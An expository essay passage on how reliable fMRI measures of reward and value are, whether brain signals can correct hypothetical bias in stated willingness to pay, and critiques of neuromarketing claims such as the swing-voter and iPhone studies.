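In region X, the variance is 5.33 between people and 0.67 within them, so the ICC is 0.89. In region Y, the variance within people is 1.33 and there is no sign of lasting differences between them, so the ICC is 0. Region Y still responded to money in every person on both days, with a group average of 5 each day. Researchers could therefore use it to show that people respond to money, but not that Dev responds more than Ana.

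Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.4 poor and one of 0.75 or more excellent. If two people are scanned twice and scores follow a bell curve, an ICC of 0.9 means that the person with the stronger response in the first scan will also have the stronger response in the second about 86% of the time. This falls to 63% with an ICC of 0.4 and 53% with an ICC of 0.1, compared with 50% by chance.

### Comparing people and comparing items

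Anyone ordering lunch for Ana needs to know whether her brain responds more to soup than to a sandwich. That is a comparison within one person, so they don't need to know whether her brain responds to food more than Ben's does.

Suppose Ana's NAcc response is 6 for soup and 4 for a sandwich on Monday, when she is in a good mood, and 3 and 1 on Friday, when she isn't. Ben's is 3 for soup and 5 for a sandwich on Monday, then 6 and 8 on Friday. Averaged over the two foods, Ana's response is stronger than Ben's on Monday (5 against 4) but weaker on Friday (2 against 7), so researchers can't tell from these scans which of them responds more to food. But on both days, Ana's response is 2 points higher for soup and Ben's is 2 points higher for the sandwich. Subtracting one food's score from the other's cancels out anything that raises or lowers both by the same amount.

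The subtraction works only if researchers measure both foods in the same session. If they measured Ana's response to the sandwich on Monday and to the soup on Friday, the sandwich would score higher, 4 to 3.

Subtraction also can't remove noise that affects each measurement separately, because the difference between two scores contains the noise from both. The effect of a low ICC on preference decoding therefore depends on its cause. If mood shifts all of a person's responses up or down together, researchers can't rank people but may still be able to rank items for each person. They can't do either if every measurement is mostly noise.

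### How stable are responses to reward?

The best-known estimate comes from *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?* (Elliott, Knodt and colleagues, 2020), which collected 1,146 intraclass correlations (ICCs) from 56 articles covering 90 experiments. The average ICC was 0.397 in the 77 experiments that reported every ICC they calculated and 0.705 in the 13 that reported only ICCs above some threshold, so selective reporting can make fMRI look much more reliable than it is. ICCs were lower in regions deep in the brain than in the cortex, which is a problem for studies that rely on the nucleus accumbens (NAcc).

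Elliott and colleagues then looked at 11 common tasks in two newer projects. One had scanned 45 people twice, about 140 days apart, and the other had scanned 20 people twice, about 79 days apart. All the tasks produced the expected response in the group average, but the ICCs for the regions they were meant to activate ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. The recommended minimum ICC for interpreting one person's score is 0.9.

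Measurements of the average thickness of the cortex in the same people had ICCs of about 0.95, so the scanner itself isn't the problem. Elliott and colleagues attribute the low reliability to the tasks, which psychologists designed to produce the same response in everyone. A task that does this well leaves few differences between people to measure.

Reliability could also depend on how researchers analyse the data. In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported on 70 teams' analyses of the same dataset on risky choice, and later researchers cite the study as evidence that even group results depend on analysts' decisions. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, tested whether better decisions could make individual results more reliable. They used scans from three groups of 60, 81 and 119 young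 people who had played a game in which a cue shows how much money a quick button press can win. Participants played it twice in each of two sessions, which were more than a year apart on average.

Demidenko and colleagues analysed these scans in 240 ways, varying, for example, how much they blurred the images and how they corrected for head movement. For each analysis, they calculated the median ICC across the voxels that responded to the task.

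| | Average of the 240 analyses | Best of the 240 analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs in the same session | 0.11 to 0.18 | 0.43 to 0.55 |
| Two sessions | 0.15 to 0.21 | 0.34 to 0.53 |

The ranges cover the three groups of people. Even the best analysis of each group had only poor or fair reliability. Average reliability in the nucleus accumbens (NAcc) was poor.

Most of the improvement came from changing what researchers compared the winning cue with. Comparing the cue for a large prize with a cue for no prize isolates the response to money. Comparing it with unlabelled parts of the task raised the median ICC by 0.17, but the result is harder to interpret because it may also include the response to seeing a cue or preparing to press a button. For example, someone whose visual cortex responds strongly to any picture could have a very stable score that has little to do with reward.

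The group results were much more stable. Maps of each group's average activity typically correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 between the two sessions, so a researcher who saw only these maps could easily overestimate how stable each person's response was.

### Noise or mood?

A low ICC could mean the scanner measures each response badly, or that it accurately measures a response that keeps changing. Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, tried to find out which by scanning four people about twice a week, yielding 44 usable sessions. In each session, they played a button-pressing game and a card-guessing game for money, and rated their mood and alertness. Halfway through, they listened to music while thinking about a happy memory, which raised their mood ratings by about 10 points out of 100.

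Retest ICCs ranged from near 0 to 0.15 for the ventral striatum and from about 0.10 to 0.35 for a brain signature of reward, even though the sessions were only days apart. Mattoni and colleagues also measured split-half reliability by repeatedly dividing the trials from each run into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed. Split-half reliability was about 0.6 for both measures in the button-pressing game and a little under 0.5 in the card game.

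They concluded that retest reliability was low because the response really changes from day to day, not because of noise. On average, mood and alertness accounted for 8% to 20% of the variation within a person, depending on the game and the measure, and for as much as 31% in one case. If a good mood makes someone keener to win $3, a stronger response on a good day isn't an error. The same goes for hunger, which raised the response to food pictures in most of Chang and colleagues' volunteers.

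This may be partly right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each person provided at most 24 runs of each game, and Mattoni and colleagues related the brain response to three ratings, two of mood and one of alertness. In an ordinary regression on 24 runs, three sets of random numbers would account for about 13% of the variation on average. The happy memory, the only direct test of mood, had no significant effect on the brain response across the four people, although the response to the prospect of a prize rose slightly in most comparisons. An ICC based on four people is also very imprecise. These four were all young, White and educated, and if they responded to money in similar ways, their ICC would be low however well the scanner worked.

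The split-half result doesn't rule out noise either. The two halves of a run share a head position and the same few minutes of scanning, and Demidenko and colleagues warn that estimates from within one run can be too high for reasons like these.

Their own data suggest that noise plays a large part. If changes in mood from day to day were the main problem, two runs in the same session should agree much better than two sessions a year or more apart. But the ICCs for runs were slightly lower. This is partly because each session's score averages two runs, which cancels some noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* measurements, when each has a reliability of *R*:

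reliability of the average = *nR* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*R*)

An *R* of 0.18 rises to about 0.31 when two runs are averaged. The ICC between sessions should be about the same if people's responses did not change from one session to the next, but it was 0.21. Mood and other slow changes could explain that drop. The much larger gap between 0.31 and a perfect 1 must come from noise or from changes within a single session, such as boredom.

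A larger experiment gives more support to the idea that the signal varies with people's state. Flournoy, Bryce and colleagues (2023), in *A precision neuroscience approach to estimating reliability of neural responses*, scanned 30 teenage girls up to ten times, a month apart, while they looked at frightened and calm faces. Retest reliability was again low, and consistency within a session was higher. Month-to-month changes within each girl accounted for almost half the variation in responses across the group, and some of these changes coincided with changes in mood, sleep and stress. Flournoy and colleagues call these links suggestive, and findings about responses to frightened faces may not apply to responses to reward.

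If both explanations are partly true, comparing items within a session avoids the effects of mood but not the noise. That would fit the snack and shopping experiments, in which such comparisons beat chance by only about ten percentage points.

### What low reliability costs

Low reliability also hides real relationships between the brain and behaviour. Suppose researchers want to know whether people with a stronger NAcc response to money take more financial risks. Errors in either measure weaken the correlation they find:

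observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

The true *r* is the correlation researchers would find with perfect measures. The table below assumes a true *r* of 0.30 and a reliability of 0.8 for the measure of risk-taking. The last column shows how many people researchers would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

| Reliability of the brain measure | Observed correlation | People needed |
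|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 134 |
| 0.4 | 0.17 | 270 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 361 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 1,087 |

Mattoni and colleagues give the same figures for reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, but for a reliability of 0.8 they give 53 people instead of 134. Their figure would be right for a correlation of 0.375, which is the result of dividing 0.30 by 0.8 instead of multiplying them.

Few studies are close to these sizes. The typical fMRI study published in 2023 had about 30 participants, according to *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*. A larger sample also only helps show whether two things are related across people, so scanning 1,087 people would not make Dev's own score more accurate.

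The true correlations between brain measures and traits are probably much smaller than 0.30. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) used data from about 50,000 people to correlate brain measures with traits such as cognitive ability and mental health. In their main analysis of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in new data was 0.16. With 25 people, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction. Small studies therefore find some large correlations, but only about 5% of links replicated in samples of under 500.

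Most of these measures were of brain structure or resting brain activity, but the results for activity during tasks were similar. *Neurofunctional underpinnings of individual differences in visual episodic memory performance*, a study of people memorising pictures, found that correlations between brain activity and memory became stable only in samples of more than 500 people.

Better reliability would not have solved the problem, because a measure can be very stable and still have little to do with what someone wants to predict. Marek and colleagues report a reliability above 0.96 for cortical thickness and about 0.9 for the tests of ability and mental health, so measurement error can hardly have hidden a strong link between them. Brain structure was less closely related to people's traits than brain function was, even though researchers can measure structure more reliably.

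Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that models combining many brain measures can replicate without thousands of people. Koban's decoder of delay discounting, for example, worked on new people after training on only 110. Marek and colleagues also exclude experiments that compare conditions within the same person, where effects tend to be larger. Their warning therefore applies to inferring a person's tastes by comparing that person's brain with other people's, but not to comparing one person's responses to soup and a sandwich.

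### Are signatures more reliable?

Elliott's average of 0.397 comes from studies of single regions. Philip Kragel and colleagues argued in a 2021 reply, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, that this average gives too negative a picture because brain signatures are much more reliable. They cited eight studies of pain and a large study of people looking at emotional pictures, in which signatures had ICCs above 0.75 over short intervals.

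Kragel and colleagues also pointed out that some uses of fMRI don't require stable differences between people. A signature may only need to show reliably whether a mental state is present, which they call task reliability. They found excellent task reliability over about four months in one of the datasets Elliott's team had used. Their point is fair, but it applies to distinguishing conditions that affect almost everyone in the same way, such as winning and losing, and not to telling which of two snacks Ana prefers.

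An overlapping team tested a pain signature in more detail. Han, Ashar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect sizes and test-retest reliability of the fMRI-based neurologic pain signature*, reported these results:

| Time between measurements | Trials per person | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | about 70 | 0.84 |
| About five days | 30 | 0.74 |
| About a month | 5 | 0.46 |

The number of trials fell as the interval grew, so the table can't show how much of the decline was due to time. Han and colleagues varied the number of trials within a day and found that excellent reliability required at least 60 trials.

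Though reliable, this signature was only moderately related to who reported more pain overall (an effect size of 0.49), while it was strongly related to which of a person's own trials hurt more (1.45). Han and colleagues conclude that it can't serve as a substitute measure of how people differ in the pain they report. If a signature of value behaved the same way, it might help rank Ana's lunches without showing whether she enjoys lunch more than Ben does.

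So far, signatures of reward are far less stable than those of pain. The one Mattoni and colleagues tested was usually more reliable than the ventral striatum alone, but its reliability didn't exceed about 0.35. One reason may be that painful heat produces a stronger and more consistent response than the chance of winning $3.

### How much scanning would be enough?

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how much scanning is needed to compare people properly. Reaching the recommended reliability of 0.9 takes about 14 sessions if a single session has a reliability of 0.4, and 81 if it has a reliability of 0.1. Marek and colleagues put the cost of scanning at about $1,000 an hour, so hour-long sessions would cost about $14,000 or $81,000 per person. The formula assumes that errors in different sessions are unrelated and that the person's underlying response doesn't change, which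 may be optimistic over 81 sessions.

Longer sessions can't fully replace additional sessions. In Mattoni's experiment, split-half reliability stopped improving after about 25 reward trials, or roughly 50 trials counting the neutral or losing trials needed for comparison.

How reliably neural measures can rank items depends on how many times a person sees each one. If each snack needed 25 viewings of ten seconds, 20 snacks would take almost an hour and a half. The twenty-fifth look at a bag of crisps is also unlikely to produce the same response as the first. Even with 11 measurements of each item, Levy's team predicted choices only slightly better than guessing.

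*Test–retest reliability of approach‐avoidance conflict decision‐making during functional magnetic resonance imaging* (McDermott, Kirlic and colleagues, 2021) compared the stability of choices and brain activity in the same task. Thirty adults chose between, for example, a pleasant picture with no payment and an unpleasant one with 6 cents, then repeated the task about 17 days later. People's willingness to put up with unpleasant pictures for money had an ICC of at least 0.77, while activity in the anterior cingulate cortex during the decision had an ICC of 0.51. The highest ICC for any brain region was 0.69, in the striatum, but this was for activity while people looked at the unpleasant pictures after choosing.

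These are still comparisons between people, based on averages over many trials. To test a readout of one person's preferences, researchers would need to scan that person looking at the same snacks on two days and check whether the same snacks produced the most activity both times. They should also have the person rate the snacks each day. If the ratings kept the same order but the brain responses didn't, the changes in brain activity would probably be noise. If both changed in the same way, perhaps because the person had skipped breakfast, the scanner would have detected a real change in what the person wanted.

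## Can brain signals correct what people say when nothing is at stake?

Ratings are cheap to collect, but they don't commit people to anything, and people's answers often change when they have to pay. Some economists have proposed using brain activity to correct for this difference, known as hypothetical bias.

When nothing is at stake, people tend to overstate what they would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous. This bias is well established, and the evidence Smith and colleagues cite includes two meta-analyses, by List and Gallet (2001) and Murphy and colleagues (2005). The overstatement tends to be larger for public goods such as national parks than for things sold in shops, according to *Altruism costs*, perhaps because a park has no market price to guide people's answers.

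Even for ordinary products, people can greatly overstate what they would pay. In an experiment from Kang's dissertation at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), 11 students said what they would pay for each of 200 products, such as board games and headphones. They were then told to bid for the same products in a BDM auction, in which one bid would count for real. Their real bids were about 60% lower.

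Clean coastlines aren't sold, so governments can't learn what one is worth from what people pay and have to rely on surveys. Suppose a million households say they would pay an average of $30 each to clean up a coast, and the work would cost $20 million. That implies a benefit of $30 million, so the project looks worthwhile. But if the households would really pay 40% less, the benefit is only $18 million, which is less than the project costs.

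### Learning from goods that people can buy

Smith and colleagues ran their snack experiment as a first step towards a method they call non-choice revealed preference. A non-choice response is any reaction that researchers record while a person isn't making a real decision, such as an answer to a hypothetical question, a change in pupil size or brain activity during a scan.

To value the coastline, researchers would start with goods that people can buy, such as boat trips and park passes. They would record people's responses to these goods with nothing at stake, then let the same people make real purchases. They would fit a model that predicts the purchases from the responses, and test it on goods they had left out of the fitting. Finally, they would record people's responses to the coastline and use the model to predict what those people would pay for it.

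This can work even if the responses aren't truthful. If people always say they would pay twice what they really would, the model will learn to halve their answers. But the relationship between responses and real choices has to be the same for the coastline as for the other goods. Suppose the brain's response to a boat trip rises by one unit for every $10 the trip is worth to someone. If the coastline produces a response of five units, the model will value it at $50. But if three of those units come from pride in supporting a good cause, which boat trips never aroused, the coastline is worth only $20 to that person. Because the coastline isn't for sale, no purchase will reveal the mistake.

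Smith and colleagues, who had often heard this objection, reply that economists make predictions beyond their data all the time, and that whether anyone can check a prediction depends on what it is about, not on the method behind it. They also argue that it is reasonable to trust the relationship where no test is possible if it has passed many tests and holds across a wide range of goods, including some similar to the one in question.

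The reply is a sound defence of the method, but brain data haven't met the demanding standard it sets. The experiment tested only snacks. Smith and colleagues hoped that brain activity would add information because automatic processes outside people's awareness influence their choices. They began with fMRI because it covers the whole brain, and planned to look later for bodily signals that carry the same information and are cheaper to measure.

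### What changes when the choice is real

Kang and three colleagues scanned people making hypothetical and real choices, and published the results as *Hypothetical and Real Choice Differentially Activate Common Valuation Areas* (2011). Kang's dissertation gives a detailed account. Before the scan, 24 men said what they would pay for each of 200 products. The researchers set each man's price at the median of his answers. In the scanner, he made 50 hypothetical decisions about whether to buy a product at that price. He then learned that his next 50 decisions, about products he had valued similarly to the first 50, could cost him real money. After the scan, he made real decisions about the first 50 products too.

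The men said yes to 53% of the products when the choice was hypothetical and 38% when it was real. When they saw the products from the hypothetical choices again and had to decide for real, they said yes to 40%. In the real choices, they typically acted as if the products were worth 40% less to them than they had said.

Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the vmPFC, and in the ventral striatum rose with a product's value in both real and hypothetical choices, but the link was stronger in real ones. The orbitofrontal cluster where activity rose with value covered 223 voxels in real choices and 47 in hypothetical ones, although such counts depend heavily on the statistical threshold. In the anterior cingulate cortex, the link passed a strict threshold only in real choices, but it passed a looser one in hypothetical choices too. Some of the difference could also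 come from how the researchers measured value. They scaled down each man's stated values to fit his real choices, and the same rise in activity looks steeper when it is spread over fewer dollars.

People therefore said yes more often in the condition where their brains showed a weaker value signal. This counts against the idea that imaginary purchases inflate people's sense of value in a way that a scanner could detect and subtract.

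*fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* (Kang and Camerer, 2013) reports the opposite bias when people paid to avoid something. In the scanner, 27 people bid up to $4 for the right not to eat foods such as pigs' feet or a large dollop of wasabi. Bids averaged $1.63 when the choice was hypothetical and $1.92 when it was real. If people only treated imaginary money as less valuable than real money, their hypothetical bids should have been higher here too. Kang and Camerer think people also underestimate how disgusted they will be, and that this outweighed the effect of bidding imaginary money. The real bids always came second, so seeing the foods again might have contributed to the increase.

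In the real bids, activity in the vmPFC, the insula and the amygdala (a region often linked to fear) was stronger for the *less* unpleasant foods. A researcher who took insula activity as a sign of disgust could have ranked the foods backwards. Kang and Camerer suggest that people reacted most to the foods they expected to have to eat because they had bid little to avoid them. They call this a speculative reverse inference and propose testing it by telling people straight after each bid whether they will have to eat the food.

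Neither experiment showed that brain activity could predict who would reverse a stated choice. In the product experiment, the drop from 53% to 40% amounts to only six or seven products per person, and Kang reports that there were too few reversals to train a useful decoder. Activity in the anterior cingulate was unrelated to how much each man lowered his casual valuations when money was at stake, although the researchers suspected that this region makes the adjustment. A model without brain data did better, predicting with about 70% accuracy whether a hypothetical yes would hold, compared with a baseline of 50%. It used only the product's adjusted value and how quickly the man answered. A quick yes to a product that was barely worth its price was especially likely to turn into a no.

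### Does the correction carry over?

These two experiments also give a rough test of whether a correction learned in one setting works in another. The product experiment suggests cutting stated values by 40%, which would lower the average hypothetical bid for avoiding a food from $1.63 to $0.98. The average real bid was $1.92, so the correction would more than triple the error.

The gap between hypothetical and real choices differs for other decisions. *Congruence of BOLD Response across Intertemporal Choice Conditions* found no significant difference between the two in how steeply people discounted delayed money when choosing between $100 later and less money sooner. But Kang and Camerer cite research in which people said they would give up more money to spare someone a mild electric shock than they did when the shocks were real. In the brain-imaging experiment *Differential neural circuitry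 and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions*, hypothetical decisions about shocks engaged a network associated with imagination, while real ones engaged the amygdala and anterior cingulate.

The food experiment gives little support to the argument that brain data are needed because the brain's response might be a steadier guide to real choices than people's answers are. Activity in the value regions rose with the value of products even when the choice was hypothetical, but with unpleasant foods the researchers found no such trend in the vmPFC until the choice was real. People's hypothetical answers were still informative. Across the 50 foods, average hypothetical and real bids had a correlation of 0.91, and adding about 30 cents to every hypothetical bid would have removed most of the bias in the averages.

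Kang and Camerer conclude that models trained on hypothetical choices will have limited ability to predict real purchases, because brain activity differs between the two kinds of choice.

### Using a scan to make honesty pay

Attaching consequences to people's answers can create the opposite problem. If neighbours share the cost of a garden, and those who say they value it most pay the most, each has a reason to understate how much they want it. Economists call this free-riding.

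Ideal rules would meet four conditions. The group would get the garden only if it was worth the cost, honesty would be everyone's best strategy whatever the others did, the payments would cover the cost, and nobody would expect to lose by taking part. Economists have proved that no rules based only on what people report can always meet all four. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich, Camerer and colleagues (2009) got around this result by adding a brain scan, which didn't need to be very accurate.

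In a made-up example, Ana values a garden at $9, and her neighbours will build it whatever she says. She owes $6 if she reports a high value and $2 if she reports a low one. She also pays a $40 fine if her report differs from a prediction, based on a brain scan, of whether her value is high or low. Everyone gets $16 back, which is the average fine for an honest person when the prediction is right 60% of the time.

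| How often the scan is right | Ana's average payment if she is honest | Her average payment if she reports a low value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10 | $6 |
| 55% | $8 | $8 |
| 60% | $6 | $10 |
| 70% | $2 | $14 |

If the scan is right with probability *p*, lying raises her expected fine by (2*p* − 1) × $40. At 60% accuracy, that is $8, twice the $4 she would save in tax. A less accurate scan can also deter lying if the fine is larger.

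In the experiment, ten people in a scanner played 50 rounds as members of groups of 5 to 25. In each round, the researchers told them what the good was worth to them, which was either low (up to $2) or high ($8 to $10). A decoder later guessed from their brain activity whether they had seen a low or a high value. Under the rules, honesty was the best strategy for people with a low value if the decoder was right more than 50% of the time, and for people with a high value if it was right more than 55% of the time.

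The participants reported high values honestly 99.5% of the time and low values 96.5% of the time. The groups achieved 93% of the greatest possible benefit, whereas theory predicts 23% for the best rules without a scan.

The participants' honesty depended on what they believed about the decoder. The researchers had told them it was 60% accurate, based on an earlier experiment with 14 people, and gave them no feedback as they played. Its actual accuracy was 56%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, so it may have been no better than guessing. People who used such a system repeatedly would learn how accurate it was. The researchers also calculated that high-value and low-value people both gain on average only when accuracy is above 60%, so at 56% some might have done better not to take part.

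Even at 60%, one honest person faces a gamble. Ana would pay $30 four times in ten and receive $10 the other six, for a garden worth $9 to her. Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that people who dislike risk may refuse to take part. Their own participants received their average earnings over 50 rounds, which greatly reduced the effect of luck.

### Learning to control the signal

Krajbich and colleagues acknowledge that the rules might fail if people could interfere with the scan, but argue that people have a reason to help it work, because a more accurate scan raises their expected earnings. In the example, going from 60% to 70% accuracy saves Ana $4. But this holds only if she is honest. Suppose she learns to picture a small number whenever she thinks about the garden, so that the scan reads "low" 60% of the time. If she also reports a low value, she pays $2 on average, compared with $6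 if she were honest and left the scan alone.

In the neurofeedback experiment in Japan, people learned to produce a chosen pattern of brain activity, though only with help from a scanner. A person could defeat the scan more crudely by moving. Kang and Camerer had to discard four people's scans because of head movement, and anyone running such a system would have to decide what to charge people whose scans were unreadable.

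Krajbich and colleagues point out that the rules would work with any informative signal of value, not only a brain scan, and suggest pupil size or facial muscle activity. A guess based on whether Ana has her own balcony might work just as well if it was right 60% of the time, and she couldn't change the guess by thinking about small numbers.

The experiment also left out the hardest part of measuring value, which is discovering what people prefer. The researchers assigned each value and showed it on a screen, so the decoder could have succeeded by telling large numbers from small ones. Caltech reported that Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, could imagine scanning a random sample of the people who would benefit from a new highway, instead of holding a vote on whether to fund it. That would require a decoder that could tell how much people value highways, and there are no real highway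 purchases to train it on.

### Cheaper remedies

Smith and colleagues list the main ways economists reduce hypothetical bias without a scanner. With a certainty scale, people say how sure they are of their answer, and researchers can count a doubtful yes as a no. In a "cheap talk" script, the interviewer urges people to answer as if the decision were real. Some researchers ask people to swear a solemn oath before answering. Some surveys let people express support for a cause separately from saying what they would pay, so they don't have to name a large sum to show that they care.

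Another option is to remind people what else they could buy with the money. This lowered hypothetical values in one experiment that Kang and Camerer cite. It makes sense if people overstate values because they forget those alternatives, but it could increase the error for unpleasant things, which people already undervalue when the choice is hypothetical.

Statistical calibration is the closest rival to the neural method, because it works in the same way but uses people's answers as the only non-choice response. For the 11 students who bid on 200 products, Kang found that

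real bid = $0.67 + 0.42 × stated amount

This formula turns a stated $20 into about $9. That may be accurate enough for a government that needs an average, but it can be badly wrong for one person. When Kang fitted a separate line for each student, a stated $20 corresponded to a real bid of $15.60 for one and $1.73 for another. A brain measure would be useful if it could distinguish these two students before they made any real choices, but the anterior cingulate result doesn't suggest that it can.

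Smith and colleagues wrote that the limitations of the existing remedies are widely acknowledged, and Kang wrote that no technique works reliably. A better remedy would not have to use brain scans. Imai, Kang and Camerer (2019), in *When the eyes say buy*, tested whether people's attention during hypothetical choices could help predict their real purchases. Tracking a computer mouse improved the predictions slightly, but tracking people's eyes did not.

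Another approach is to ask more questions. Douglas Bernheim, who worked on the snack experiment, also studied subjective reports with Rangel and two other colleagues. The title of their 2013 paper states the finding: *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions*. For coastlines, such questions have the same weakness as a scan, since how their answers relate to real choices may differ between kinds of goods. But questions are cheap enough that researchers can test this relationship on far more people and goods.

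None of these experiments compared a brain scan with a certainty scale, an oath or a calibrated survey on the same choices. Kang's product experiment came close, because the men marked every answer in the scanner as strong or weak. With more products, and therefore more reversals, the same design could show whether a scan can identify any strong yes that will turn into a no.

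## Do neuromarketing companies' claims hold up?

Advertisers, like economists, worry that people's survey answers don't match what they later buy. Neuromarketing companies sell measurements of the brain and body as a way around this problem. Their customers are mostly large firms that want to test commercials, packaging or prices before spending money on them.

*Uncovering Emotion* (Stipp and Woodard, 2011), a report for the Advertising Research Foundation, an American industry body, describes eight of these companies. NeuroCompass used fMRI to predict what people prefer and whether they will buy it. Sands Research used EEG and eye tracking to produce a "Neuro-Engagement Score". MSW/LAB sold separate indices of relevance, activation, attention and memory, based on EEG, skin conductance, eye movements and reaction times. At Sensory Logic, trained coders watched videos of people's faces for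 movements of 43 muscles. The report's sponsors included American Express, General Motors and Colgate-Palmolive. In 2015 Nielsen, best known for television ratings, bought Innerscope, another of the eight. By 2026 some websites were offering brain scores without measuring anyone, using an AI model to simulate the brain's response.

The evidence a company needs depends on what it claims. To claim that one commercial will outsell another, it needs a record of accurate forecasts. To claim that a commercial makes people anxious, it has to show that its signal distinguishes anxiety from other states. And if it advises a client to cut a scene, it should have tested the commercial with and without that scene.

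### The swing voters

In the summer of 2007, Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues scanned 20 American swing voters while they looked at photos and videos of presidential candidates. They published the results in a New York Times opinion article, *This Is Your Brain on Politics* (2007). Three of the seven authors worked for FKF Applied Research, a company that sold marketing studies based on fMRI. The table shows some of the article's interpretations, along with other things that activate the same brain regions.

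| What voters saw | Active region | Interpretation in the article | Other things that activate the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton (voters who had rated her low) | Anterior cingulate cortex | Unacknowledged impulses to like her | Pain, gaining or losing rewards |
| Mitt Romney | Amygdala | Anxiety | Positive emotion, intense smells |
| John Edwards (voters who had rated him low) | Insula | Disgust and other negative feelings | Almost anything that grabs attention |
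| Fred Thompson | Superior temporal sulcus and inferior frontal cortex | Empathy | Language, among others |

The claim about Clinton required three inferences. Iacoboni and colleagues took activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign of inner conflict, the conflict as a sign that voters were fighting an urge to like her, and that urge as a chance for her to win them over. The first inference fails because the region responds to much besides conflict. Even if the voters felt conflicted, they might have been torn between disliking Clinton and disliking her opponents. The researchers also had no evidence that such conflict changes votes, although they could have asked the same people to rate her again a few months later.

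Chance could have produced some of the results. The article mentions seven candidates and seven brain regions, and often reports men's and women's results separately. That allows 98 comparisons, of which about five would be significant at the 5% level even if the voters had responded identically to every candidate. The authors didn't report how many comparisons they made.

Three days later the newspaper printed a reply from 17 neuroscientists, *Politics and the Brain* (Aron, Badre and colleagues, 2007). They objected that most brain regions are involved in many mental states, and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to evaluate its conclusions. One of them, Brian Knutson, had published the shopping experiment earlier that year, so signing the reply did not mean rejecting all prediction of behaviour from brain activity.

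Iacoboni defended the article by pointing out that most of his critics made reverse inferences too. *Growing Pains for fMRI* (Miller, 2008) reports that Poldrack, who had drafted the letter, agreed and called the practice a problem the field had to confront. Iacoboni's point is fair about neuroscience, but it doesn't show that voters were anxious about Romney. As a better test, Poldrack suggested training a decoder on responses to things known to cause anxiety, such as spiders and hypodermic needles, and checking whether photos of Romney produced a similar pattern. The training data would also need responses to exciting but pleasant pictures, or the decoder might only detect arousal.

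Iacoboni and colleagues wrote that Barack Obama and John McCain had failed to provoke strong reactions. By June 2008 the two were competing for the presidency. Their nominations are embarrassing for the article but don't refute it, because party members have more say over nominations than swing voters do, and the researchers said only that Obama had yet to make an impression on some voters. A more serious problem is that the voters had rated Obama fairly high on the questionnaire, but the researchers gave more weight to the scans without having shown that they were more accurate.

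### In love with a phone

In 2011 the same newspaper published an article by Martin Lindstrom, a branding consultant, titled "You Love Your iPhone. Literally." Lindstrom and a company called MindSign Neuromarketing had scanned eight men and eight women aged 18 to 25 while they heard or watched an iPhone ringing and vibrating. He reported a flurry of activity in the insula, which he associated with love and compassion, and concluded that people respond to their phones as they would to a partner or relative.

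Poldrack (2011) replied in *NYT Letter to the Editor* on behalf of a group of neuroscientists (45, according to Scientific American's *Suspect Science*). They wrote that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that decision-making studies link it more often to negative emotions than to positive ones. Four years earlier, Iacoboni and colleagues had interpreted insula activity as disgust.

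The one-third figure limits how much the insula activity could show. Even if love always activates the insula, and everything else activates it a third of the time, the Bayes factor is 1 / (1/3), or 3, on the border between weak and moderate evidence. Someone who had thought there was a 1% chance that people love their phones as they love their families should raise that to about 3%.

Even this overstates the evidence, because it compares love with an average experiment, when the most likely alternative is that the phone simply drew the listener's attention. Yarkoni (2011), in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, noted that sudden sights and sounds draw attention and said he would expect almost any picture or sound in a scanner to activate the insula. If a ringing phone activates it whether or not the listener loves the phone, the Bayes factor is 1 and the scan is no evidence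 of love. Yarkoni also quoted Poldrack's observation that well-known studies of people in love had found activity in reward regions, not in the insula.

Lindstrom set out to test whether iPhones are addictive, and reported that the volunteers' brains lacked the usual signs of addiction. Yarkoni objected that addiction is defined by behaviour, such as being unable to stop despite the harm, and that nobody had a brain measure accurate enough to diagnose it. Activity in the ventral striatum would not have shown addiction either, since food, money and attractive faces all activate that region.

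Lindstrom defended the work by saying that MindSign's methods were standardised and its results completely reproducible. Poldrack, in *Signers of letter to the editor of the New York Times*, answered that no standard method exists for telling from fMRI whether someone loves a thing. Even reproducible results would not have shown that the volunteers loved their phones. If MindSign played a ringing phone to another 16 people, their insulas would probably respond too, whether the cause was love or surprise. A more useful experiment would have compared the volunteers' responses to their own phones, a stranger's phone, a doorbell and the voice of someone they loved.

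### Coke, Pepsi and the buy button

Stipp and Woodard trace the industry's rise to a cola experiment by the neuroscientist Read Montague, which Samuel McClure, Montague and colleagues published in 2004 as *Neural Correlates of Behavioral Preference for Culturally Familiar Drinks*. The 67 participants took taste tests and sipped Coke or Pepsi in a scanner. When they didn't know which drink they were getting, activity in the vmPFC correlated with the preference they had shown in a blind taste test. When they saw a picture of a Coke can before a sip of Coke, activity rose in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A picture of a Pepsi can had no such effect.

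The researchers suggested that memories and cultural associations can change a preference based on taste. However, a test with two paper cups of Coke had already shown that the brand mattered, because people tended to prefer the cup with a label to the one without. The scans added a hypothesis about how the label works, but they didn't give Coca-Cola a better way to find out who prefers Coke.

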